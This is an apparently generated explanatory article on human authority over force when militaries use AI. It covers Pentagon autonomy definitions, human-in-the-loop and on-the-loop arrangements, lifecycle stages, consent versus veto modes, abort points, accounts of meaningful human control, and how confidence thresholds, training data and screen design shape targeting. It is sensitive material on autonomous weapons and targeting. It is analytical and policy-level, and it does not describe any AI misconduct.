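# Who authorises irreversible force when militaries use AI: human control from design to assessment

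## What has to be decided before a weapon is used?

Human control over military AI means the arrangements by which people decide when, where and against whom armed forces use force with the help of software. Some machines have picked out their own targets for decades, such as the guns on warships that find and shoot down missiles. Governments formally took up the question of human control in 2013, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. It has grown more pressing as AI has spread into cheap drones and the programs that military staffs use to choose targets. The stakes are high because a commander can cancel an order or recall a drone but cannot undo an explosion.

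Armies use a chain of command to settle who may decide to use a weapon. It runs from the political leadership through generals and unit commanders to the person at the weapon, and the holder of each post can authorise only certain actions. A platoon leader may be free to return fire, for instance, while a strike on a building in a crowded city needs the consent of a general or a minister. In the United States, the combatant commands are near the top of the chain. Each is a headquarters that directs the forces for one region or function. Governments change this structure as weapons change. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had announced in a speech on September 30 plans for a twelfth combatant command, for autonomous warfare.

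Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom forces may use their weapons. They often forbid attacks that the law of war would allow, perhaps because a government fears a wider war. In its policy on autonomy, the Department of Defense applies them to anyone who authorises or directs the use of a weapon, or operates it. Authorising force is an act that only certain people may perform, and no one may use force without it. A recommendation, whether from a staff officer or a program, changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. Authority also includes smaller powers, such as the power to propose, veto or abort, which different people may hold.

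### Four kinds of system

Many debates use definitions from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared it with the 2012 version and found the central definition intact. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. (To engage a target is to attack it.) The Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which tests the definitions against weapons already in the field, reports that the White House ordered the Pentagon in mid-2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

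The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably counts as an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It homes in on enemy radar signals and dives without an operator's approval. A newer example is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and strike a target while jamming cuts it off from its operators.

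An operator-supervised weapon is also autonomous, but its operator can watch it and halt its attacks. The usual example is Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. A missile at close range leaves the crew too little time to approve each shot, so they let the gun fire by itself and stand ready to stop it. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts cited Phalanx to show that such defensive weapons have protected UK forces for decades.

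A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, the operator flew the drone and picked the target. The guidance system could then pursue that target even if the radio link failed.

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action to people, but does not fire weapons itself. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and marks possible targets. Definitions written for weapons fit such software poorly. Just Security found no clear place in the Pentagon's categories for AI agents that plan an operation and offer commanders a set of options.

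Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend more on orders than on hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon that can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which makes the Altius, as fielded, semi-autonomous. A military could remove that requirement without building a new drone.

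The word "selected" is also unclear. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful whether a person has selected those targets, and the directive does not settle the question.

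### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon, people tend to sort the same weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it attacks. With a human on the loop, it attacks without waiting for approval, but someone watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can intervene. The first arrangement roughly corresponds to the semi-autonomous weapon, and the second to the operator-supervised one.

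The difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is what happens if the human does nothing. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) describes an imaginary command system that finds threats and suggests responses to a commander. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action. In its automatic mode, by contrast, the Phalanx gun fires unless its crew stops it.

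The loop vocabulary captures that difference well, but it covers only the last moments before an attack. By the time an operator approves a strike on a screen, other people have decided, some of them years earlier, which shapes the software treats as a tank, how much of the evidence the screen displays, which district the drone searches and how many seconds the operator has to answer. Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at the British defence ministry's laboratory, accept in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that the loop image is clear but object that it oversimplifies. They draw on a NATO research team that divided human control into six factors, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose among the possible actions, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability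 to predict its behaviour. A label such as "in the loop" concerns only the second, so an operator it describes may still have no time to decide, or have plenty of time but no idea why the software picked the target.

Live supervision is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish note that an enemy may jam the link, an incoming missile may be too fast, one person may have too many machines to watch, or the information may be too complex for anyone to follow. People must then exercise control in advance, by limiting the weapon's area, time and behaviour and setting the conditions under which it shuts down. Dutch officials adopted a similar position, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) count this among the overly permissive approaches, and a planner indeed cannot know who will walk into the area an hour later. Still,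 an officer who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes may control its effects more tightly than an operator who has four seconds for each of a hundred proposals.

The Pentagon requires that its weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting.

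### From a slide in Geneva to nine stages

Diplomats had reached much the same view of the loop by 2018, when a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons met in Geneva. Its chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, showed a diagram, later known as the "sunrise slide", of the "touch points" at which people and weapon meet: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and finally use, including the power to abort. Some delegations wanted to add an earlier point for national policy and the decision to buy a weapon, and a later one for assessing its performance. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists six, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Some delegations warned against treating the "human in the loop" as a "silver bullet". They argued that spreading control over many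 points did not dilute responsibility, because accountability applied at every point.

Engineers and academics then divided the line more finely. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), the work of a research group at the engineering association's standards body, covers the whole life of a military system with the aim of settling who is responsible at each point. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, sets out its nine stages:

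1. decisions taken before any development starts
2. research and development
3. purchase
4. testing, to establish that the system works and meets its requirements
5. education, training and the fitting of people to the system
6. political and strategic judgements
7. command of the operation
8. use in combat by the unit on the spot
9. review, after which the system returns to use or retires

Five activities, including risk assessment and legal evaluation, continue through all nine stages. Nadibaidze's document is a "map of practices" from AutoPractices, a University of Southern Denmark project that asked lawyers, soldiers, engineers and others what helps people keep control of military AI systems. The project's final product, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), is a toolkit built with 49 such contributors. It keeps the nine IEEE stages, adds recommended practices to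 each, and lists the people these practices mainly concern.

The number of stages depends on the purpose. Assaad and Hepworth, who focus on engineering, reduce the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. Five are enough to examine who authorises force.

| Stage | What people decide | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? | IEEE stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The system's purpose, its limits, what the screen displays, how a person can intervene | Political and military leaders set the aims; designers and developers fill them in | Yes, but late changes are slow and call for new tests | 1 and part of 2 |
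| Training of the model | Which data the model learns from, how people label them, what error rate is acceptable | Developers and the people who select, label and check data | Yes, by retraining and retesting, though hardly in the middle of a mission | Part of 2 |
| Assignment to a mission | Whether to use the system, where, for how long and against what | Commanders, within limits from political leaders | Yes before launch; afterwards only while someone can still reach the weapon | 6 and 7 |
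| Engagement | Whether this attack goes ahead | A commander or operator with the authority; for an autonomous weapon, possibly nobody at that moment | Only up to the last abort point, the latest moment at which a person can still prevent the effect | 8 |
| Assessment | What the attack hit, whether to strike again, whether to keep, change or retire the system | Commanders, with analysts, lawyers and technical experts | A mistaken finding, yes; the damage, no | 9 |

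The table has no row for stages 3 to 5 of the IEEE list. Purchase, testing, legal review and the instruction of soldiers are checkpoints between the training of a system's model and its first mission. IEEE's fifth stage concerns the training of people, whereas a model's training is part of research and development.

Small decisions near the top of the table can affect many of those below. Contributors to the AutoPractices Project said the layout of a screen can have "domino effects", because an operator cannot judge with too little information or keep up with too much. They also warned that a model trained mainly on data from one region may not work as intended in another. A commander who deploys it there without knowing this is relying on testing that was never done. The project therefore advises setting limits on area, time and type of target early, and explaining the reasons to the people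 who will use the system.

The stages also do not follow a neat order. Some systems keep learning from new data in the field, in what the toolkit's contributors called "tiny AI lifecycles", so a system may differ from the version testers approved. Assessment can lead straight back to engagement. In Assaad and Hepworth's example, the software sends a reconnaissance team to check the result of a strike and then starts working out further courses of action.

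Sources disagree about how far human control can rely on the early stages of a weapon's development. An essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argues that people have the most control over an autonomous weapon during political decisions and early research, and the least at the time of use. Its model is air crash investigation, in which investigators search the records to find out who trained the pilot badly or built the faulty part. The UK government likewise says it builds in accountability from the first concept to the decision to deploy. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, accepts that people matter throughout the lifecycle but fears that the British approach relies too heavily on research and development and neglects control in operation. Records from the design stage can help to establish why a weapon hit an ambulance.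 Preventing such a strike is a different need, and design work can meet it only if the designers foresaw the case or left someone the means to intervene.

A system can therefore have a person at every stage and still attack a target that nobody clearly decided to attack. The designers leave the hard judgement to the operator. The testers certify the system for the conditions they could foresee, and the commander relies on their certificate. The operator sees a target that the software has already marked, assumes that others have checked it, and confirms it. Diplomats call this "nominal human control". Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes "distributed agency", spread over many places and connected systems, and doubts that it is a simple problem with a fix. The AutoPractices Project warns that senior officers may also believe they have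 more freedom to decide than earlier choices have left them. The delegations of 2018 trusted accountability to run through all the touch points. Whether that trust is justified for a particular attack depends on who could have refused it, at which stage, and whether that person knew the choice was theirs.

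## What counts as authority over the use of force?

Six powers, or decision rights, cover most of what happens between the first mention of a target and the inquiry after force is used. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the holder of each does nothing.

| Decision right | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put forward a target or a plan | Nobody considers that target |
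| Approve | Permit an attack that may not otherwise happen | No attack |
| Veto | Forbid an attack that will otherwise go ahead | The attack goes ahead |
| Carry out | Fire or steer the weapon, once someone has approved | No attack, unless a machine does it |
| Abort | Stop an attack that has begun | The attack continues |
| Review | Examine the result, correct the procedure, assign blame | The result stands unexamined |

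A pilot's authority over the use of force can vary with the kind of strike. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for a Washington think tank, describes three kinds of air strike. If the target is a building on a planned list, lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already cleared it, and the pilot only carries out the attack. If a threat appears mid-mission, the pilot may have to approve the attack personally, within seconds. If the aircraft is supporting troops, the main responsibility may lie with a controller on the ground.

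Authority also differs from physical ability. A gunner can pull the trigger at any moment but is allowed to do so only with approval or under a standing rule such as self-defence. A general can have the right to approve a strike without having the means to launch it. People who approve force must also be free to refuse, or they are only passing on someone else's order.

Software that only proposes targets can still greatly influence which ones a commander chooses, because a commander who picks from the software's list will not pick a target that isn't on it.

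### Consent and veto

The distinction between approving and vetoing a machine's action is older than military AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely, set out ten levels of automation. They range from level one, where a person makes every decision, to level ten, where the computer acts regardless of the person. The important step for weapons is from level five to level six. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level six it informs the person of its chosen action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.

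Suppose an air-defence operator's software marks an approaching aircraft as hostile and starts a 20-second countdown. In consent mode, the battery fires only if the operator presses a key before the countdown ends. In veto mode, it fires when the countdown ends unless the operator has pressed the key. The aircraft is actually an airliner with a broken transponder, but the operator is busy with another alarm and never presses the key. The battery shoots the airliner down in veto mode but not in consent mode.

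The operator has the same rank, training and screen in consent mode and veto mode. In consent mode, the operator has authority over the shot because the battery may not fire without the operator's act. In veto mode, the officer who switched the battery to automatic fire has already authorised the shot by approving an attack on anything the software would mark as hostile. An investigator who asks only why the operator did not veto the shot will miss the officer's decision.

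A heavy workload widens the difference between a consent rule and a veto rule. Suppose the software marks 30 aircraft in the time an operator needs to examine 10. Under a consent rule, the operator can approve up to 10 shots after examining the targets, plus any approved without looking, as people under pressure tend to do. Under a veto rule, at least 20 shots go ahead unexamined.

A veto can still be the better arrangement, as it is for the guns that defend ships against missiles. To decide whether to rely on one, commanders have to judge before an attack how many of the objects that nobody has time to examine will be real missiles, and how much worse it is to let a missile through than to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

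A consent rule also does not guarantee that anyone decides. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. It can run with a person approving its fire, with a person supervising it, or with no person involved. Even when a person must approve its fire, they have very little time to do so, and a former operator said that this kind of involvement was near the limit of human reaction.

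In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues addressed a weakness in the ten levels by separating four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A weapon can leave the first three to the computer and wait for a person's consent before the fourth. It would still count as level five on the old scale, well within human control.

### When authority expires

Approval, veto and abort must all happen before the last abort point, after which the attack is irreversible, even if nothing has exploded yet. For a bullet or an unguided shell, that point is the moment of firing. For a missile that accepts commands in flight, it comes later, but always some time before impact.

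For a missile that flies for 60 seconds, the last abort point comes 53 seconds after launch if an abort signal takes two seconds to arrive and the missile then needs five seconds to steer clear. If the operator takes eight seconds to recognise a school bus on the video and press the abort key, the bus must appear on the video by second 45. If jamming permanently cuts the link at second 30, the last abort point is instead second 28, and the operator may not know that it has passed.

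By second 55, it is too late to stop the missile from hitting the bus. An order to abort has no effect, even if the right officer gives it for an excellent reason, and neither does a commander's approval of the strike. The only right that can still be meaningfully exercised is review. Identifying who really has authority over an attack therefore requires knowing who holds each right, when they receive information that might change their mind, and whether they can still act on it.

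Some campaigners have wanted to make a late abort point compulsory. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, called for a means of rapidly suspending or aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have never been able to call back a thrown rock, and that such a rule would arguably outlaw whole classes of accepted weapons, beginning with the sling. They are right that accepted weapons have long lacked a means of recall, but a stone lands within seconds and cannot choose a different target on the way. Circumstances have far more time to change when a drone keeps searching for half an hour after anyone could recall it, so whoever decides to launch it has to take far more into account.

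DiNapoli compares the supervisor of a drone swarm to a person making popcorn in a microwave, who cannot control each kernel but can switch off the oven when something burns. The comparison fairly describes control over the operation as a whole, but by the time the supervisor learns that anything is wrong, it is too late to abort the attack on the first person the swarm targets by mistake.

### Three accounts of adequate control

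A person can consent to a use of force before it happens without having any control over it. In the standard example, someone in a room must press a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person doesn't know what the target is. Theories of human control are attempts to specify what this person lacks.

The most widely used phrase is "meaningful human control", which Article 36 introduced in a 2013 paper on British policy. The group set three conditions. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, so failing to object does not count. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes,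 2016), a background paper for diplomats, gives the full phrase as meaningful human control "over individual attacks". By then the group was also asking for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and the potential for timely intervention. According to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*, people must control attacks at the most basic tactical level, so a general's control over the campaign is not enough.

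Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that fits the way armed forces already fight. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft beyond the range of sight, relying wholly on sensors and computers, and few people would say that the pilot lacks control. Their version also has three conditions:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful
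- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training

The list does not include the ability to intervene after launch. Not everyone in the chain needs complete information. A pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, who then bear responsibility for that choice.

Horowitz and Scharre also point out that some supporters of the phrase want it to be a design principle that helps armed forces obey the existing law of war, while others want it to be an additional rule. Under such a rule, a weapon could satisfy every existing law and still be illegal because it lacked human control.

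In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a theory from the philosophy of free will. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The two philosophers treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive one condition for meaningful human control from each test.

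The first condition is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, the system would detect children at the target and the attack would change, but it would not report children who were not there. Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

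The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that only commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because no single person understands both.

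Control in this sense does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is therefore clearly to blame.

The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a duty to design weapons that make such judgement possible. The Department of Defense also requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and the weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. None of this requires a person to judge each target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft bill that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of judgement.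 Under that wording, it might no longer be enough for a weapon to make judgement possible.

### The commander who never sees the target

The accounts agree about the person with the button and the light, but they disagree about a harder case. A commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a square of farmland, ten kilometres on each side, between 2:00 and 2:40 in the morning. She has read the test reports and knows how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for tanks. An hour ago, scouts told her that the farmers had left. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can abort the mission after launch. At 2:25 it finds a vehicle, classifies it as a tank and destroys it, although nobody has approved that specific target.

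She probably lacks control under Article 36's conditions. She took a positive action and will answer for the result, but she had no information on why the drone chose this vehicle, and nobody could intervene. A defender of the mission could reply that the whole forty minutes were a single attack, and that she was well informed about it. That defence depends largely on how much an "individual attack" can cover. Article 36's insistence on the lowest tactical level suggests that it would not apply the term to an operation spanning a hundred square kilometres.

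She has a better chance of meeting Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. Her decision was conscious and informed, the drone had been tested, and the conditions do not require that she be able to abort the attack. But she also had to know enough to ensure that the attack was lawful. She may have known enough if the area had been evacuated, but she could not have in a town. Horowitz and Scharre's own examples are easier to judge than this one. In most of them, someone has chosen a particular target, and in the others, such as the guns that defend ships, a person is watching and can switch the system off.

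The commander meets the tracing condition, since she understands the drone and knows that she is responsible. The tracking condition is harder to meet, because she would have called off the attack if the crew had been surrendering or a family had been sheltering beside the vehicle, whereas a drone that recognises only the shape of a tank would carry on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that current systems which start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment are not under meaningful human control. Unlike some critics of these weapons, they do not require a human decision close to the moment of attack, and they allow people to gain control by simplifying the environment, as a city can by giving driverless cars their own lanes. But they reject the view that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedure has done enough, because the procedure may oblige her to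 understand the weapon's software, weak points and behaviour among civilians without ensuring that she does.

The American phrase permits the mission if the weapon has passed its tests, the attack is lawful, and approving an area and a time is an "appropriate" level of judgement here, but she cannot tell from the wording whether that last condition is met.

Several authors have tried to say when advance approval is good enough. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes a test of time, geography and discernment; the commander has already fixed the first two. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows from the advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them once they can no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would work out an "advance control directive" without time pressure, after training with the system and watching it in simulations that slow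 down its fast decisions and speed up its slow ones. This would produce a better informed commander, but the analogy is weakest where it matters most. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas commanders authorise force against other people. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that the situation is not the one the patient had in mind, but no one is with the drone to do the same.

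For DiNapoli, control is meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes, whether as a designer, operator or supervisor. Less control in one role calls for more in another. In his example, a commander orders a drone to attack a man of 30 to 40 in a blue hat at a given location, and it kills a civilian. If several men there wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with those who built and tested it. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but more control in one role cannot always make up for less in another, because testers can measure how well a drone tells blue from yellow but cannot predict who will be wearing a blue hat when it is used.

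The tracking condition therefore seems to be the right test for the case of the commander and her tanks, because it depends on whether something could happen between launch and impact that would have changed her mind but that the drone would not detect. At 40 kilometres an hour, a returning farmer could drive from the edge of the square to its centre in under eight minutes. The scouts' report was an hour old at launch and nearly an hour and a half old when the drone struck. The commander had real authority over the decision to launch, but her authority over the strike at 2:25 depended on how reliable her forecast was that nobody would come home. A smaller square, a shorter mission or a target that does not resemble anything civilian would make that forecast more reliable.

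### Are the terms too vague to use?

Two people can accept every phrase above and still disagree about the drone. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" might be no more than a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. At best, the phrase shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls the term a placeholder. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, states agree that people must remain responsible for lethal decisions, but not on what makes their control meaningful. The American alternative is no clearer. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping its ambiguous wording when it had the chance to clarify it. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", which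 The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists alongside the American and NATO formulas, leaves open what involvement is appropriate in a given context.

Defenders of a flexible standard reply that only context can determine what it requires. A squad entering a house, a submarine firing a torpedo and a ship under missile attack need different kinds of control, and a rule precise enough for one would not make sense for the others. DiNapoli adds that the law contains many such standards. The law of war requires "all feasible precautions" without listing them, and civil courts have long asked what a reasonable person would have done. States can accept a flexible standard more easily than a strict one, and its meaning then develops through practice.

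The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the comparison with the reasonable person offers less reassurance than it seems to. Courts gave that standard its meaning by applying it publicly in case after case, with judges who had no stake in the outcome. Few decisions about targets reach a court, and armed forces keep most of the records secret. The people who decide what is "appropriate" will often be the ones who want to use the weapon. A commander can at least define the context in writing before launch by specifying the area, the duration, the kinds of target, the maximum number of attacks, and the events that would end the permission. An outsider with access to that order could check whether the strike at 2:25 fell within what she approved, which would not be possible from the word "appropriate" alone.

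## What is settled when the system is designed and trained?

A commander who writes "tanks only" in an order depends on choices that developers made earlier, perhaps without knowing where the weapon would be used. These choices include the learning method, the training data and the design of the operator's screen, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises three journal articles by Trabucco.

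Seven technical choices matter most to a commander. Practice differs between systems, but the usual division of powers is roughly this:

| Choice | Who normally makes it | Can the commander see it? | Can the commander change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target categories | The armed service states what it needs; developers turn that into categories | The names, yes; the exact definitions, less often | Can switch a category off if the software allows it, but not add one |
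| Training data and labels | Developers and the people who label the data | Rarely, beyond a summary | No |
| Confidence threshold | Developers set a default | Only if the screen or manual gives it | Only if designers included a control |
| What the screen shows | Interface designers, with advice from users | What it shows, but not what it leaves out | Minor settings |
| Default actions | Developers, within the service's safety rules | Yes, through training and manuals | Can choose among the modes provided |
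| Behaviour when the link fails | Developers, within the same rules | Yes, if the manual covers it | Sometimes, before launch, from preset options |
| Updates | The supplier and the office that manages the system | Through a notice, if someone sends one | Can request an update, but not write it |

The Department of Defense requires its combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval. This is sensible, since a commander who alters a weapon in the field is using one that nobody has tested. It also means a developer's mistake usually remains until someone outside the command corrects it.

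### Categories, data and labels

A target category is a label that the software can attach to an object. Suppose a model has only the categories "military vehicle", "civilian vehicle" and "other". An army ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law of war protects it unless someone uses it to harm the enemy. The commander can order everyone to spare ambulances, but the software has no category for them, so a person has to notice the ambulance in the picture.

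Most models of this kind learn from examples that people have labelled. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up, calls this supervised learning, in which the model finds patterns that link the images to the labels. The model therefore learns the labellers' habits too. Labellers might mark every pickup truck with a mounted gun as military, and also every pickup with anything on its bed when the image is blurred. The model may then learn to flag farmers' pickups carrying pipes. Testers who use the same labels will not find the problem, because they will count the model's mistakes as correct.

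A model trained on data from one region may fail in another, and even a model trained on data from many regions may fail in some of them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that has learned from data on many climates but that its developers test only in temperate parts of Europe. As they adjust it to do better in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them. This is a warning about how such models tend to behave, not a result from a particular weapon, but it suggests that a commander should ask where a system did well in tests as well as what data it learned from.

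Commanders may not be able to get answers about a system's data. In 2023 the Pentagon began to require data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, but it did not specify that this includes commanders. Scharre (2023) linked the change to the rise of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. According to Just Security, commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bullets, as long as experts explain the risks to them. That is fair, but the experts have to describe gaps in the data in terms a commander can use, such as "untested in snow".

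### The confidence threshold

A model that detects vehicles typically gives each object a score for how closely it matches what the model has learned. The confidence threshold is the lowest score at which the software nominates an object as a possible target. If developers lower the threshold, the software finds more real vehicles but also flags more objects that aren't vehicles.

The following numbers are illustrative. An area holds 100 military vehicles and 9,900 other objects, such as cars, sheds and farm machinery. At a low threshold, the software finds 95% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. At a high threshold, it finds 80% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other objects.

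| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations | 95 | 80 |
| False nominations | 198 | About 10 |
| Vehicles missed | 5 | 20 |
| Share of nominations that are correct | 32% | 89% |
| Time to check them all, at two minutes each | Almost 10 hours | 3 hours |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the software as 98% accurate at the low threshold, because it sorts 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Yet two out of three objects on the commander's list are not military vehicles. Military vehicles are so rare among the 10,000 objects that the 2% of other objects flagged by mistake outnumber the 95% of military vehicles flagged correctly.

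The best threshold depends on how many people will check the list of nominations, how long they have, and whether the next step is a reconnaissance flight or a missile. With enough skilled people to check every nomination, the low threshold is better, because they can discard the 198 mistakes and give the commander 95 real vehicles. It is far more dangerous if one tired officer has half an hour to check them all. But the high threshold misses 20 vehicles, which may later be used to kill the commander's own soldiers. Developers who set a default months earlier don't know these circumstances, even though their choice determines what reaches the commander.

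The list can also become less accurate even if nobody changes the threshold. If 90 of the vehicles withdraw overnight, the low threshold produces 9 or 10 correct nominations alongside the same 198 false ones. Even at the high threshold, about 8 are correct and 10 are false. An officer who learned before the withdrawal that nine out of ten nominations were correct would be wrong to rely on that figure afterwards.

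Letting the commander adjust the threshold helps only if the commander is also given the error rates for each setting, measured in similar conditions. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the software is right nine times out of ten. Staff under pressure to produce more targets could also lower the threshold without anyone deciding that more mistakes were acceptable.

The Department of Defense makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. These are standards for a weapon's performance, and the department's directive does not settle who sets the score at which a given program flags a truck, or whether the commander must know it. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply at all to software that only proposes targets. For weapons, the department aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable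 levels" while still achieving the mission. In 2023, as Human Rights Watch noted, it added that this does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk by never attacking. No usable weapon could meet that standard, but someone still has to decide what rate of error is acceptable, and a developer who sets a threshold may be making that decision without realising it.

### What the screen leaves out

Two screens can present the same model's result very differently. One draws a red box around an object and labels it "tank". The other shows that the model scored the object 0.61 for a tank and 0.35 for a lorry, and that the image is 40 minutes old. The second screen gives an operator more reason to hesitate.

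Just Security warns that a poor interface can push operators towards a particular answer, and that their power to intervene becomes largely symbolic if the screen hides uncertainty. The Pentagon requires a weapon's interface to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements without showing the operator that the software had almost classified a target as a lorry.

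An operator with four seconds cannot read a page of caveats, so the designers have to decide what to leave out. They can do that well only if they know how much time the operator will have. The commander is often further from the system than the operator is. If the staff copy only the red boxes into a briefing, the person who approves the strike may never see the scores or the age of the images.

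### When the weapon cannot ask

Under Pentagon policy, a weapon must be able to complete an attack within limits of time, area and other conditions that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. The limit on area was new in 2023. Designers therefore have to turn the commander's intentions into things a machine can measure. Time and position are fairly easy, but it is much harder to specify when an attack would no longer be what the commander wanted.

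A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive further instructions. Its designers can program it to fly home, circle until the link returns, continue towards a target that someone has already approved, or search for new ones. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications were not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version does not state this rule. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need senior officials' approval. But designers no longer have an explicit rule for lost links, which they should treat as a normal condition because jamming is common in war.

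### Updates after fielding

A model can become less reliable in the field, even if nobody changes it, when the enemy repaints its trucks, the season changes, or the army replaces a camera. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models which advise commanders may drift in ways that operators cannot detect. GC REAIM expects commanders at the operational level, between national strategy and the unit in combat, to watch for such changes and to update systems after further review. These commanders are likely to depend on the supplier to retrain the model. The supplier's power over a system in service is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the American president had barred companies from disabling models that the military has deployed.

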